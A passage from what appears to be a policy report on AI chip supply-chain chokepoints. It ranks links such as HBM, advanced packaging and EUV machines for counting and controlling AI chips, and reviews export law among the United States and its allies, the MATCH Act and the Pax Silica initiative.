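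Advance warning weakened most of the deliberate cut-offs. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing its rules only in July and the Netherlands only in September. China's imports of such tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The EUV ban is again the exception, because no Chinese fab had received a machine before the ban began.

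Accidents and deliberate cut-offs also end differently. After an accident, everyone wants the plant running again. Customers and toolmakers helped to repair Naka, and most buyers later went back to their old suppliers. A country under an embargo gets no such help, but it has a lasting reason to pay for alternatives. Anyone judging by past accidents will therefore underestimate how long a cut-off can hurt and learn little about what the target will build in response.

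None of the seven cases includes a long outage at a leading logic fab, an HBM plant or a CoWoS line. The case for treating these facilities as single points of failure depends on their market shares and replacement times, because no one has seen a months-long outage at any of them.

### The links against the seven tests

| Link | Necessity | Concentration | Stock cover | Replacement time | AI share | Ease of counting | Legal reach |
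|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process materials | High, though fabs can save gas | A third of helium from Qatar, about 90% of EUV photoresist from Japan | Weeks to months | Weeks to months for gases, longer for EUV photoresist | Low | Poor | Japan for photoresist, many governments for gases |
| Silicon wafers | High | Five firms make 90% | 2–3 months in 2011 | Months | Low | Fair | Japan and others |
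| Package materials | High for large chips | One firm makes about 90% of T-glass, another over 95% of build-up film | Probably weeks | A year or more | Unclear but rising | Poor | Japan |
| EUV and coating machines | High | ASML has all of EUV, Tokyo Electron over 90% of coating | Years, because fabs keep their machines | Beyond 2030 for EUV in China | Low | Very good | Netherlands and Japan |
| Leading logic plants | High | TSMC makes about 90% | Little beyond chips in process | 2–4 years for a new fab | About 12% | Fair | Taiwan |
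| HBM | High for most designs | Three firms | Little, except at Huawei | Years | Over 90% | Very good | South Korea and United States |
| Advanced packaging | High for most designs | TSMC does about 90% | Little | About two years for a large expansion | Over 90% | Very good | Taiwan |
| Finished chips | High | Nvidia leads a few designers | 20.2 million already in use | Years for Chinese designers | All | Good at the plant, poor after sale | United States and Taiwan |

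AI's shares of logic, HBM and packaging are estimates for 2025. Its share of logic has probably risen since, because the newest AI chips compete with phones for 3 nm wafers.

On the first four tests, the clearest single points of failure are TSMC's leading fabs, its packaging plants and the HBM lines. Three companies make HBM, but none has enough spare capacity to replace another. The plants that make T-glass and build-up film rank just below these. The supply of lithography and coating machines is even more concentrated, but a fab can run for years without a new machine.

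### Two rankings

The ranking for control assumes that the aim is to deny AI chips to a particular country.

| Rank | For accounting | For control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced packaging | EUV and coating machines |
| 2 | HBM | HBM |
| 3 | Finished chips | Leading logic plants |
| 4 | Leading logic plants | Finished chips |
| 5 | EUV and coating machines | Advanced packaging |
| 6 | Package materials | Package materials |
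| 7 | Silicon wafers | Process materials |
| 8 | Process materials | Silicon wafers |

These are judgements, and the top two places in each column are firmer than the rest.

Advanced packaging ranks first for accounting because it happens in a small number of plants and almost every unit that passes through it is an AI chip. It ranks fifth for control because a rival can build packaging lines faster than it can replace the other links. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity almost fivefold in two years, and Amkor, SPIL and Intel already offer alternatives.

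Lithography and coating machines, by contrast, are better suited to control than to counting. An inspector could easily track every EUV machine that ASML ships, but could not tell from that count how many AI chips a fab makes, because the same machine also prints phone chips. The machines are useful for control because they take a long time to replace, though a ban also holds back the target's other advanced chips.

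Logic foundries are a better point of control than finished chips because a foundry can refuse to make a restricted design, while a chip can be smuggled or rented out once it is sold. This works only if the foundry knows who the customer is, and in Huawei's case TSMC did not.

HBM ranks second in both columns. Inspectors can count the stacks, few companies make them, and a limit would not affect most other products. But designers can avoid HBM, as Huawei did with the 950PR.

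The ranking of links for control would change if governments wanted to cap the number of AI chips worldwide instead of denying them to one country. High-bandwidth memory and packaging would then rank first, because a cap on either would barely affect phones and cars. A worldwide limit on lithography machines would take years to work and would restrict the supply of every kind of advanced chip.

Published proposals favour the links that are good for counting. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two would restrict exports of fab equipment, and the same two would cap production.

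### Four forms of control

| Form | When chip supply falls | What else it stops | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting output | After about 8 weeks for packaging, 10 or more for a fab | Little at a packaging plant, phone and PC chips at a fab | As long as the order stands |
| Licensing shipments | At once for finished chips, unless buyers get notice | Little, if it covers only AI chips or HBM | Years, if the sellers' governments agree |
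| Allocating scarce supply | Within weeks for finished chips, months for new production | Whatever the last buyers in the queue would have made | Until supply catches up with demand |
| Withholding tools | After years, or sooner if it includes servicing | The target's phone, car and memory chips | Until the target has its own tools |

Halting output sounds the most drastic, but it does nothing about chips that companies already have. Suppose every plant that packages AI chips stops for 100 days. At a steady rate, the year's output falls by

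100 ÷ 365 = 27%

If the plants normally make 9 million chips a year, the world gets about 2.5 million fewer. The 20.2 million chips already installed keep running, so the world ends the year with 26.7 million chips instead of 29.2 million, or about 8% fewer.

CNAS reports, however, that production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year, so the loss from a halt depends on when it happens. If production triples smoothly over the year, a 100-day halt at the start removes 18% of the year's new computing power, while one at the end removes 39%. If the plants then run 10% faster than before, they need 1,000 days to make up for the 100 they missed.

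A halt in chip production can delay growth in computing power while governments negotiate, but it can't stop anyone from training a model on existing chips. It would also be expensive to maintain, because TSMC and the memory makers would have to pay for idle plants.

Licensing is cheaper because the plants keep working and sell to other buyers, but for the same reason it does not limit the world total.

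Allocation determines who gets AI chips and who goes without. CNAS calls the current distribution zero-sum and wants the United States to put American companies and allied democracies ahead of China. It also worries about American buyers who can't compete on price. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. The largest cloud companies plan to invest about $690 billion in 2026, roughly 23,000 times as much.

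Companies have already allocated much of the chip supply by contract. TSMC's 2 nm capacity is fully booked through 2028, and customers have reserved all the capacity of a fourth Arizona fab that is not yet under construction. A government that wanted to allocate chips itself would have to override those contracts, as the European Union's priority orders could in a declared crisis. Government allocation would also stop being effective when the shortage ended.

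Withholding tools is the slowest of the four to take effect and the most durable. An authority that wants control to be both fast and lasting has to combine it with licences on chips and HBM, which work sooner but let more through.

### How long the concentration will last

Koopmanschap and Barten think that controlling chip production is technically workable today because so few companies are involved, and that the supply chain is unlikely to become less concentrated in the coming years. They also consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible for now.

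Their argument assumes that governments successfully carry out the necessary controls. It leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after someone broke the rules. It also faces four objections about how long the present conditions will last.

TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona, where one fab already makes 4 nm chips and five more are planned. Elon Musk also wants to build fabs. Packaging is spreading to other firms faster. If TSMC's share of packaging fell from 90% to 60% and four other firms took 10% each, the concentration score would fall from at least 8,100 to 4,000. That is like going from 1.2 equal-sized firms to 2.5.

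Inspectors could still cover five companies. TSMC's expansion changes where the chips come from without adding another company. Inspectors would have more plants to visit and more governments to deal with, but a new packaging line is hard to hide from the firms that supply its HBM. New fabs take years to build, so inspectors would have time to prepare.

The industry's economics also work against dispersal. CNAS reports that memory had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones, because repeated gluts bankrupted the others. The AI boom could attract new memory makers, but a slump would probably drive some of them out.

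**Controls can prompt substitution.** ASML argues that cutting off China would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report. ASML has an interest in saying so, since China accounts for about 20% of its sales this year. But China's response to the American controls on HBM supports part of the argument. On current forecasts, those controls will be much weaker by 2028, so a government that relies on these controls alone gains only a few years.

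Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Today, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a training run that the 2025 draft treaty bans. If the compute required for a given capability halved every year, then after four years the same 16 chips could reach that run's capability in under four months.

Tracking new chips would still work, because inspectors follow each chip separately. Controls on fabs would weaken, since a small secret fab could eventually make enough chips to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become the more serious problem well before that.

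Some research already needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that look good at a small scale still need larger experiments, so chip controls would slow this research without stopping it.

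Scher concludes that a halt would have to restrict research too, and lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions or support compliance, from whistleblower rewards to inspectors at AI companies. Scher informally estimates that making the research illegal would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but no direct evidence supports that figure.

A treaty could make violations somewhat easier to detect by setting a higher limit on the size of training runs, because breaking it would take more chips. But a higher limit would also permit more powerful models. Four of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

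The falling requirement is the most serious of these three objections because nothing in the chip supply chain can reverse it, and it is a reason to act early. Scher and colleagues also argue for acting early on their draft treaty, warning that delay makes hardware more likely to spread and supply bottlenecks more likely to loosen.

**Dependence on a few governments.** The links that rank highest for control are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. If one of these governments refuses to take part, its companies can supply whatever the others withhold, or block the inspections.

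### What allied law allows

CSIS surveyed the export laws of the main American allies as they stood in early 2025 and found that all of these countries can require licences for listed goods, even goods that no international agreement covers. The Netherlands used a clause in EU law that lets member states restrict exports for public security. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking tools on its list under a 1949 law.

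Beyond such lists, their powers are much narrower than those of the United States:

- EU countries can't use export law to blacklist a company and have to rely on sanctions instead. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.
- None of the allies surveyed uses export controls to stop its citizens from servicing or advising an advanced chip fab, although South Korea and Taiwan have other laws that can restrict this.
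- None has a real equivalent of the American rule that covers goods made abroad with American technology.

During Japan's 2019 dispute with South Korea, Japanese firms got around their own government's export controls by moving production of the restricted chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. Some of the fall in Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports may therefore reflect relocated production, with customers still buying from Japanese companies.

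These powers are best suited to machines, HBM and finished chips, which a list can describe by their technical features. They are less suited to logic dies, because a description of a die doesn't reveal who will use it.

Export law can also act like a production halt, because parts of a chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the finished chip reaches the customer. If South Korea stopped licensing HBM exports to Taiwan, much of the world's AI chip packaging would stop once stocks ran out. But export law cannot limit chips that a country makes and uses at home, so a worldwide cap would also need new domestic laws.

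Formal international controls change too slowly to fill the gaps. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses, requires consensus among its members, which include Russia, and adding an item can take three years.

The United States can claim authority over foreign tools directly. Since December 2024, its rules have covered chipmaking tools made abroad if they contain any American chip, and the rules count any chip made with American machines as American. CSIS notes that this definition covers practically every chip in the world.

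The MATCH Act, which would extend American restrictions on foreign toolmakers, is testing how far allies will accept such claims. It would cover immersion DUV lithography machines, which are less advanced than EUV machines, and support for the DUV machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

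On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply key parts to ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

The Dutch government has used its power over ASML before. None of these objections rules out a control that the allies negotiate, but they make it risky to plan on permanent compliance. CSIS similarly attributes the earlier delays to weak coordination or a lack of political will, as well as to gaps in the law.

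### Pax Silica

The obvious forum for agreeing such controls is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. American officials announced it in 2025 as a way to "unleash the economic potential of the new AI age" (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). The Netherlands joined in June 2026 (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026), and the EU signed the group's declaration on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bean counts 24 countries in the group, plus the EU and Taiwan (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

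On paper, the group includes every government whose consent is needed to use the top four links for control. Some observers have called it a club that could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disagrees, noting that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. It sees the initiative partly as a way to promote American technology.

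The group's most relevant step so far is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies from illicit transfers and set up five working groups. The declaration doesn't ban any trade or create treaty obligations.

The declaration's ten signatories included Japan, home of Tokyo Electron, and South Korea, home of the two largest HBM makers, but not the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. Even a binding version could support only export controls by the United States and its partners. An agreement with China would need a different institution, because Beijing would not accept a count or a production limit run by a group of American allies.

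Pax Silica also has an aim that conflicts with control. The San Francisco Declaration calls for more diverse suppliers and fewer excessive dependencies, a sensible protection against earthquakes and blockades. If the members achieve this, they will have more plants that can make HBM, package chips or weave glass cloth. Losing any one plant will then do less damage, but a restriction will need the agreement of more companies and probably more governments.
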